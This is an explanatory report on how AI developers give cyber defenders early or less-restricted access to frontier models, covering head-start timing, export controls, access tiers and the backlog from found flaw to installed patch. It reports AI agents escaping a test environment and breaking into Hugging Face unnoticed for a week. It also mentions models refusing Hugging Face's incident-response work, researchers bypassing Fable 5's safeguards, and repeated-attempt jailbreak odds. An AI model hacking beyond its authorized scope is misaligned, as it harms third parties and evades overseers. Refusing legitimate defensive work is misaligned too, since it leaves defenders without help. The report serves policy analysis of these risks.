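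Three days later, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its existing model with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced security work in testing, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary version. Defenders could start looking for flaws during the delay, but with a weaker model than the one they were preparing for.

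*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the US government was among Astra's testers by 1 September. OpenAI first released the model on 3 September, to organizations in Daybreak, its program for defenders. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described this stage as a chance for businesses to address vulnerabilities. But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers were due to get the model "in the coming days", so the chosen businesses had very little time with it before other customers. Their longer-lasting advantage was access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, which OpenAI kept from ordinary customers.

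Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November, but that date alone doesn't show how long any defender had the model beforehand.

### The June export controls

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to an Anthropic statement summarized in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled the models for everyone.

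The department could act despite the voluntary approach of the executive order issued ten days earlier, because the order's licensing clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, and the department used a separate power over exports.

The department restored Mythos 5 to a defined set of trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 began to return worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 was available only to US organizations. According to Coleman, Anthropic had agreed in exchange to strengthen Fable 5's filters, look actively for security risks and work with officials on protocols.

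These controls did little to lengthen the head start. They kept Fable 5 from attackers for 19 days, but they also kept Mythos 5 from its trusted partners for the first 14 of those days. A partner that depended on Mythos 5 gained five days at most, and a foreign partner may have gained none. The better argument for the controls is that they gave Anthropic time to repair the safeguards, and the repaired safeguards could keep the model from attackers for much longer than 19 days.

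Five U.S. senators criticized the process in a letter of 3 August 2026. They accepted that the security concern might have been real, but called the official response "ad hoc and unpredictable". They worried that customers who might lose an American model without notice would turn to Chinese ones, and noted that one Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. This is weak evidence of what customers will do. The worry about predictability is more convincing for defenders, since a hospital that relies on a model to patch its systems needs to know that the model will still be available next week.

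### What ends a head start early

Counting from the day defenders get a model, their lead time is

$$L = \min(p + s,\ g,\ \ell)$$

where $p$ is the time until public release, $s$ is how much longer the safeguards keep attackers from using the dangerous capabilities, $g$ is the time until another developer releases an equally capable model that attackers can use, and $\ell$ is the time until a leak or theft. A developer chooses $p$. It can influence $s$ and $\ell$, but it has little control over $g$.

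**Weak safeguards.** For Fable 5, $s$ may have been as short as three days, though the people who found the bypass were researchers and the senators described it as "narrow". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick the model into helping with attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the previous model, refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but a high refusal rate isn't enough to make $s$ long, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and blocks some requests with separate classifiers, so the true risk could be much lower.

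**Rival developers and open weights.** Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Wendi Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks predicted that similar capabilities would leak or appear in open-source models "within weeks", according to Claw Times. Open models took longer than that. The weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview, were released about four and a half months after the announcement, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 about five months after its release. Together with Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag, these cases put $g$ at roughly four and a half to seven months for attackers who rely on open weights.

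The senators wrote that Chinese models were "rapidly narrowing" the gap. The two matches don't clearly show narrowing, since the intervals are about the same length. But the intervals come from different tests, and two are too few to show a trend either way.

Estimates of how long other models take to catch up depend heavily on the test used. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. A later model could match that score and still be far behind on harder work. OpenAI was also concerned that the test's material may have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version with 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, and also found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. A catch-up estimate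 based only on the original test would not have shown this difference.

Rival closed models can catch up faster than open ones, as GPT-5.5 did with Mythos Preview. The head start can continue if the second developer restricts its model too, but defenders then depend on whichever company has the weakest safeguards or the loosest access rules.

**Leaks and theft.** By one reading, the private chat group's reported access to Mythos Preview reduced $\ell$ to almost zero, but Anthropic could revoke that access. A developer can't revoke access to stolen weights, and a thief can run them without the developer's monitoring and retrain them to refuse less. Theft is therefore similar to an unplanned open-weight release, except that the thief may keep it secret, so defenders may not know that their head start has ended.

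Developers use different protections against these two problems. OpenAI began requiring phishing-resistant logins for its most permissive level of cyber access on 1 June, according to Machine Herald (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation for Astra and encryption of its checkpoints, the copies saved during training, as protections against theft. Early access for the government and partners can create more accounts to protect and, if they run the model on their own computers, more copies of the weights.

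A model can also do harm before its developer releases it. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had not released both took part. Forlini reported that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week later. Hugging Face had no head start against the unreleased model because nobody had warned it.

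Open-weight models can also help defenders, which complicates the case against releasing them. When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to investigate the attack, they refused, so the company used an open-source Chinese model instead. An open-weight release ends the head start of those with special access, but it may also give other defenders their first capable model that will do this work.

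### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back its latest model for six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic wanted the time to strengthen its safeguards against misuse by attackers and against unauthorized actions by the model, such as hacking. Amodei wrote that the company might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

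Six weeks is more than three times as long as the GPT-5.6 preview, but Anthropic intended it for a different purpose, improving safeguards. Better safeguards can increase $s$, the time attackers need to get at the dangerous capabilities after public release, but they don't help a water company find or patch flaws in its software. Anthropic gave outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models, but their job is to test the models, not to protect other organizations' systems.

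Outside defenders get a warning with a rough date of mid-January. A hospital can use it to schedule maintenance before then, but a software maker that wants to search its code with the new model has to wait unless Anthropic gives it early access.

In principle, Anthropic could let trusted partners use the model during the same six weeks, so that they could repair their software while Anthropic repaired the safeguards. But putting a model that might hack without permission on a hundred companies' networks is risky, and Anthropic had restricted its use even among its own employees.

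Waiting to give partners access also shortens their head start, because other developers keep working. If an open-weight equivalent arrives five months after Anthropic finishes the model, a six-week wait uses up more than a quarter of the head start partners could have had.

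## How developers give defenders early access

In June 2025, ten months before Project Glasswing, security researchers urged AI developers to practice differential access. This means controlling who can use a model's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Defender-first access does this by giving defenders the model before others get it. A developer can also offer defenders lower prices, technical help or a version of the model that refuses fewer requests.

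The 2025 proposal had three degrees of restriction:

- Promote access, for models with modest capabilities. The developer opens the model to everyone and encourages defenders to adopt it.
- Manage access, for riskier models. The developer verifies users and gives the most trusted ones the most capabilities.
- Deny by default, for the most dangerous models. Only a handful of defenders get access. At the extreme, the owner keeps the model to itself, runs simulated attacks on other organizations at their request and tells them what it found.

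To choose a degree of access, a developer rates the model's hacking skills on a scale from zero to six, where six is the level of a well-funded state. It then considers how much harm an attack on each possible recipient would do, and how safely and competently that recipient could use the model. These considerations often conflict. For example, an electricity company is critical, but it may have decades-old control systems and nobody who can run an AI agent. The proposal was to give the model to the companies that make and monitor its equipment.

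The researchers also suggested that developers agree on a standard head start, such as 90 days for major software makers to search their own systems with a new tool. They took coordinated disclosure as a possible model, but 90 days is tighter here because software makers would have to find the flaws themselves instead of starting from a report. Glasswing's earliest partners got about 90 days (ten to fourteen weeks), while the partners who previewed GPT-5.6 got 13.

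### Project Glasswing's terms

Besides Anthropic, Glasswing had eleven launch partners. Four were large software and cloud companies (Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services), three made chips or network equipment (NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco), and two sold security products (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected them to use it to look for flaws in their own and open-source code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure individual devices and run penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a system). Partners agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

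Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. At the price of the OpenBSD search, just under $20,000, that would pay for about 5,000 similar searches, or 100 for each of the first 50 or so participants. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

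Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million going to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits were worth 25 times as much as the donations, but they couldn't be used to pay volunteers to review patches. By June Anthropic was describing checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck, so more of the money should arguably have gone to paying people to do that work.

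On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company chose organizations for which a compromise of their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many supplied software to other organizations. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

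Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, at most one in a thousand of those who would need the tools. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. The first open-weight one, GLM-5.3, arrived in less than three months, according to Anthropic's later assessment.

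### From early access to fewer restrictions

Anthropic has since reached more defenders mostly by offering them less restricted versions of models that the public can already use. It released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to approved users at the same time, around the start of September. Fable 5.1 can look for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic expected to keep redirecting some requests, including those for penetration testing and exploits, to its Opus models, according to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026). The main advantage Mythos users now have over the public is that their model will carry out more requests.

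On 6 October the company expanded its verification program for security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into the most restricted part of it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, responding to attacks and checking whether reported flaws are real. Organizations and individuals can apply.
- Red Team Access covers authorized penetration testing and exploit development. It is open only to organizations, with up to 75 users each.
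- Specialized Access covers high-risk tests of systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users per organization, and Anthropic reviews applications together with the US government.

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants must also run background checks on staff and show that they already do this work. A testing firm can cite a CVE it recently received credit for, and a smaller firm without such proof needs at least two certified testers and evidence of a recent job.

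Anthropic normally keeps data from these sessions to look for misuse, and people may review what its automated systems flag. Some organizations are exempt from data retention. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, among other things, in every tier.

These rules are much clearer than Glasswing's selection by invitation, and independent researchers can now apply. But Anthropic promises members access to its new models without guaranteeing a minimum period before public release, so members will get a head start only if Anthropic chooses to give them one.

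### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started with more recipients than Anthropic. In April, the month Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber program from a limited pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. Participants could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and could examine compiled software without its source code.

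In June OpenAI gave vetted companies and researchers a more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) noted that Anthropic was then "in limbo" with the US government, whose export controls had cut off all access to Mythos 5. A defender enrolled in both companies' programs could still use OpenAI's model, which is a good reason not to depend on a single developer.

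OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak Access and divides it into two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for work that includes attacking systems with permission. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests, and it also runs separate screening software that can block a request even if the model would have answered it. When Blue began in August, it offered GPT-5.6 Sol without the screening but with its training unchanged. Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialized tasks.

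OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed requests for advanced work, such as combining exploits or getting around a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For these requests, removing the screening made almost no difference. But the test concentrated on work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps someone analyze malware or check a patch. It also measured whether a model responded, and a model that responds more often doesn't always perform better. GPT-5.6-Cyber did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another OpenAI test of writing up vulnerabilities, probably because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

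Daybreak Blue customers have had to wait for versions of the newest models that refuse less. In September OpenAI said that Astra's advanced cyber capabilities would go first to a small group of testers and then to Blue. But under its current rules, Blue customers still get the standard safeguards on Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and only Red customers get fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working to extend the relaxed version of Astra to Blue. Until then, a hospital's security team with Blue access has to choose between a newer model that may refuse its requests and an older one that refuses less.

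GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November, comes closer to true early access. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported that it would go first to a limited number of Red customers. Red customers need separate approval to use it. According to OpenAI, it does better than Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. The chosen customers therefore have a capability that the public can't get from OpenAI.

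OpenAI added more identity and account checks for GPT-6 Cyber and more monitoring for unauthorized behavior by the model. It also trained the model on a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in to teach it to stay within the systems a user had authorized it to test.

Checks on individuals have become stricter too. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals, but individuals can now apply only for Blue. They need a paid account, an identity check and a hardware security key (a small physical device for signing in).

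Monitoring has drawbacks for honest users. In late October OpenAI told Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some members feared that they would be training a competitor. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Even then, records of security work can describe unfixed flaws, so a developer that keeps these records has to protect them as carefully as the model.

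### Google's Fairwind Program

Google has tried to make the model itself more useful for defense than for attack. It released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber on 2 September, and The Hacker News quoted the model's developers as saying they had prioritized fixing vulnerabilities over exploiting them. The model works with CodeMender, a Google agent that finds flaws, writes patches and checks them. This approach should help, but an attacker who got hold of the model could still use it to find a flaw and then have another model write the exploit.

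Google had offered the previous version, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners through a limited pilot announced in July (Google DeepMind, 2026). The new version came with a larger scheme, the Fairwind Program. Flynn (2026) reported more than 650 partners in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, over three times as many as Glasswing had in June. Google prioritizes governments, infrastructure operators and technology platforms that many other organizations use.

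Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on applicants' security history and ethical record. Partners must limit access to their internal security teams and track who uses the model, and they can't share or resell access. They can use it for authorized attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis.

Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, calls early access an "adaptation window" in which defenders can strengthen their systems. But Google released the general-purpose Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported that both models share a technical foundation. The partners' head start is therefore limited to whatever Google's specialized training added. It is probably even smaller for finding flaws, because anyone could use Fable 5.1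 for that at about the same time.

| Program | Who qualifies | Checks | What the developer relaxes | Access before the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to June | About 50 organizations, then 200, with widely used software | Anthropic's security requirements | The ban on using Mythos Preview at all | Yes, at least 63 days for the first partners |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, individuals | Photo ID or business registration; multi-factor login | Blocks on malware analysis and checking flaws | No, only fewer restrictions |
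| Anthropic Red Team and Specialized Access | Organizations with testing teams | Also background checks and evidence of past work | Blocks on penetration testing and exploits | No, only fewer restrictions |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Identity check; hardware key for individuals | Some refusals, but not on the newest models | No, only fewer restrictions |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | Stricter verification and access controls | Refusals of penetration testing and exploit work | Yes for GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval |
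| Google Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators, technology platforms | Background check on the organization; phishing-resistant login | Access to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Partly; the related general model came out the same day |

### Few recipients or many

The case for choosing a few large software makers is that their patches also protect people outside the early-access program. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a dentist's office gets the fix with its next update. Large companies also have staff who can use the model well and keep it secure, and an AI developer can monitor 50 customers more closely than 50,000.

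Large companies already have good security teams, so early access to a model may help them less than it would help a small project with no security team. They also can't fix every weakness in other people's networks. In the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack, which shut down a major US fuel pipeline, the attackers got in through a remote-access account that had no multi-factor login. The attack didn't depend on a major software vulnerability, so a patch wouldn't have stopped it. A model with access to the company's network might have found the account, but a public model or a person with a checklist might have found it too. Small operators often need help with basic security more than they need a restricted model.

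Google funds some of that help. Flynn reports that its charitable arm has given $36 million to 35 cyber clinics, which have provided free, hands-on support to more than 1,250 US hospitals, school districts and local utilities. That is about $29,000 per organization helped so far.

Besides raising the risk of misuse and leaks, wider access takes time to grant. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. An organization that applied for Red Team Access on the first day of a 13-day preview would probably not hear back until after the public release. Anyone who wants to use a short head start should therefore get verified before a new model is available to test, and developers should avoid requiring a second approval when it arrives.

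A developer can avoid part of this problem by giving people a model's results without letting them use the model directly. Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it would put Mythos 5 inside security products that hospitals, utilities and banks already use. A customer might receive a list of suggested patches but have no way to ask for an exploit. Since 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have also been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which requires a person to approve each patch.

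OpenAI's partner program lets companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

This is probably the best way to reach small operators, because it requires less skill and their existing suppliers can do much of the work. It still carries some risk, because attackers can also use a list of flaws in an open-source library. The developer therefore has to control whose code customers can scan as well as what they can ask.

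### Who decides who is protected

The main objection to these programs is that private companies decide who gets protected first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Security companies that got access could use it to improve their products while their competitors waited. The developers also have a financial interest in the choice. Forlini reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and that it declined to name the organizations testing Astra's full cyber capabilities. Without the names, outsiders can't tell whether a developer chose organizations for their importance to defense or their value as customers.

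Developers argue that someone has to choose who gets early access while safeguards are too weak for general release. Anthropic's criterion of how many people an attack could affect is reasonable, and anyone choosing would probably have included many of its first partners. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and government, might eventually take over the work. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals. So far Anthropic has involved the US government in reviewing the most sensitive applications but still runs the program itself.

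Small firms and independent researchers have a different complaint: ordinary safeguards block their legitimate work while they wait. Axios reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models. Defense Access and Daybreak Blue partly address this, but individuals who write exploits to prove that flaws are real can't apply for the tiers meant for that work. Developers say organizations are easier to check and hold responsible. That may be true on average, but independent researchers find many flaws that companies miss, and excluding them leaves fewer people looking.

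In August, Anthropic announced a further $35 million in credits for open-source software. The credits are for groups that patch widely used projects, automate patching, or try designs that resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to start with a few large grants, which makes sense if the aim is to learn what works, but means that most maintainers will wait longer. Like Glasswing's $100 million, the funding is in credits, so maintainers still need another way to pay for their own time.

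Defenders outside the United States risk getting access last. Developers have included some of them through Glasswing, which has members in more than 15 countries, and Fairwind, which has partners around the world. But membership didn't guarantee access. When the June export controls ended, only US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 at first. The US government's role in reviewing Specialized Access could cause similar delays for a foreign bank or grid operator. An attacker who breaks into one of those organizations may also reach the American companies connected to it.

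## From a discovered flaw to an installed patch

Early access to a model gives a defender a list of possible software flaws. Before that list protects anyone, people have to confirm the flaws, remove duplicates, report the rest, and then write, test, publish and install a fix for each one. AI has sped up the search much more than the later steps.

In a 22 May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic described a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. When a device connects to a bank's website, the library checks the site's certificate, a signed file that proves who runs the site. Mythos Preview built an exploit that forged certificates, so an attacker could have run a fake banking site that looked genuine. wolfSSL now has a patch, but several people had to handle the finding first.

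### Finding, confirming and reporting

AI helps most with the scan. Language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and between 22 May and 2 November its count of candidate flaws grew by about 91 a day.

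A candidate is only a crash or a hypothesis, so someone has to confirm it. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce each problem and judge how serious it is. Its public dashboard showed that by 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them real (Anthropic, 2026). AI can prepare a demonstration of the flaw for the reviewers, but the speed of review still depends on their time. Between 8 October and 2 November, the number of candidates grew from more than 29,000 to almost 38,000, while the number reviewed rose by only a few hundred from approximately 6,000.

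One flaw can produce several candidates, such as when a single missing check causes crashes in different parts of a program. Reviewers have to recognize these duplicates and find out whether someone else has already reported or fixed the flaw. Nobody has published how long this takes, but it is easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some of the dashboard's totals fell in November because many findings Anthropic had already reported turned out to duplicate its other findings. Some maintainers had therefore received more than one report of the same flaw.

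The security firm then writes a report, which goes privately to the project's maintainers. This step has its own queue. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them this way. The other 4,147 include duplicates and flaws maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report. Hiring more reviewers would lengthen this queue unless reporting also sped up.

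Maintainers can ask to skip the outside review and receive findings directly. Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings that way by November, not counting known duplicates. This is faster, but the maintainers have to check the findings themselves.

### Writing, testing and publishing the fix

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, a day longer than the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6. The true average is probably longer, because the figure can only include flaws that had been patched, and 455 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported didn't have a patch yet.

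AI can draft a fix in minutes. The maintainer then has to check that the exploit no longer works and that the change hasn't broken anything else. A model can also write and run tests for these checks, but the DARPA competition showed that a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. None of the published figures separate the time spent testing a patch from the time spent writing it.

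Companies that repair their own code can go much faster because they don't have to send a report to a volunteer and wait for an answer. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview.

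When the fix is ready, the maintainer publishes a new version of the software, often with a CVE. Anthropic normally waits about 45 more days before publishing the details of the flaw, to give users time to update. But attackers can work out the flaw from the patch alone.

In the OpenBSD crash described earlier, for example, the system checked the end of an acknowledged range but not the start. A patch would add the missing check. An attacker who compares the old and new versions only has to examine a few added lines, rather than a whole operating system, to infer that the old version accepts bad start numbers. The attacker can then send one to an unpatched system. With closed-source software, the attacker has to compare the compiled programs, which is harder, but AI can do this too.

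In *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, Condon, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, warned defenders to assume that attackers will quickly work backwards from patches to exploits. A maintainer could hide a security fix among other changes, but then administrators might not realize that the update is urgent. Automatic updates are better where people can use them, because they shorten the time in which attackers can use what a patch reveals.

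### Anthropic's counts

By 22 May, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, including 400 of these flaws. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 10,000 the partners had patched.

Anthropic gave much more detail about its separate scan of open-source software. Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202, confirming 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, some without review, and had another 827 confirmed ones still to report. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%.

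The totals for all severities are larger. A message on Openwall's security mailing list preserved some of the May figures (Openwall, 2026), and the rest come from Anthropic.

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

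Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Between those dates, an average of about three patches arrived a day, while the scans added about 91 candidates a day. Many candidates will never need a patch, because they are duplicates, false alarms or too minor to matter. But the backlog would be large even if only one in ten needed one.

### What the public ledger can show

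Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with one entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. At first, an entry contains little more than one of the hashes described earlier. Anthropic reveals the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends.

VulnCheck has followed this ledger critically. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November, Patrick Garrity found only 217 of the ledger's 7,349 entries marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists the rest as 4,866 reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. Garrity's most damaging point was that, in the eight weeks since his September count, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but the number marked as fixed had risen by just 15.

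The figure of 217 is almost certainly too low. Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same day, and Garrity himself has found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic. Timing may explain some of the difference, since the ledger reveals a finding only when its disclosure period ends, but it can't explain all of it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard already had 421 patches in early September, and the ledger should have listed all of them 45 days later. Poor record-keeping is a likelier cause. The dashboard's total rose by 208 in the eight weeks from early September, which is slow but not close to a standstill.

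Garrity also takes the rise in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding flaws first that Anthropic has yet to report, but in the ledger "duplicate" means that a finding matches another of Anthropic's own. Issues that were already known count as withdrawn. Other people do get there first in some cases, and Garrity had earlier identified 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them.

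His doubts about the findings' quality are stronger. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The outside firms' ratings were much closer to Claude's, matching exactly on 88% of 1,868 findings. But the maintainers know better how people use their software, and the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings. The 94.2% rate of real findings is also less impressive than it sounds, because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

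A ledger like this can show that a developer had a particular finding when the hash appeared and didn't change the description afterwards. It can't prove an earlier date, since the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records. It also can't show whether anyone has installed the patch, or whether an attacker already knew about the flaw. The ledger covers only part of Glasswing, because flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products never appear there (Cornelißen 2026, *Glasswing*). A low count is therefore good evidence of a bottleneck in open-source repairs but weak evidence that Glasswing as a whole has failed.

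### A worked example with 1,000 candidates

These counts allow a rough estimate of how many flaws maintainers can fix during a head start. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidates in open-source software on the first day. The "current practice" column below uses Anthropic's actual reporting rate, and the "instant review" column removes the wait for reviewers and reports. The assumptions are:

- Under current practice, 13.4% of candidates reach a maintainer (5,087 of 37,966), and all of them arrive on the first day.
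- With instant review, 94.2% of candidates are real, and 72% of those remain after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings. The 72% is the share of ledger entries that remained in November (5,276 of 7,349).
- After 30 days, 6.1% of reported flaws have a patch. This is the share from May (97 of 1,596), and it treats the reports as 30 days old on average, since Anthropic didn't publish their ages.
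- After 90 days, 26.4% have a patch. This divides the 421 patches in early September by the 1,596 reports from May, all of which were more than 90 days old by then. It is close to a ceiling, because some of those patches must have been for later reports.
- Maintainers fix the same share of flaws however many reports they receive, and every patch works.

| | Current practice | Instant review |
|---|---|---|
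| Candidates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reported to maintainers | 134 | 676 |
| Fixed after 30 days | 8 | 41 |
| Fixed after 90 days | 35 | 178 |

So even with a three-month head start and no delay before the reports arrive, maintainers would fix fewer than a fifth of the candidates. The real number would probably be lower, because each maintainer would have about five times as many reports to handle. The figure of 35 fixes under current practice is also optimistic. Anthropic's actual total in November was about 17 patches per 1,000 candidates, partly because reports go out over months and many candidates were only a few weeks old.

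Maintainers can do better if they concentrate on the worst flaws. At the 14% patch rate for serious flaws in May, the 30-day figures would be 19 and 96. All these rates come from open-source projects, so they may not hold for a company fixing its own code.

### How quickly attackers exploit a disclosed flaw

The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious vulnerabilities that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026. Exploitation began an average of three days after disclosure, and 71% of exploitation began within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). For 34 of the 43, an attacker needed neither a login nor any action by a user.

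Attackers exploit some flaws before they are publicly disclosed. VulnCheck (2026) found that 23.43% of the vulnerabilities added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day the CVE was published, down from 28.93% in 2025. No patching schedule would have protected those victims, but finding and fixing the flaws earlier could have.

Other measurements give much longer times. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) puts the median time from a CVE's publication to its appearance on the company's list at 80 days, down from 120. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, analyzed 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Their median was 272 days, and 46.9% took more than a year.

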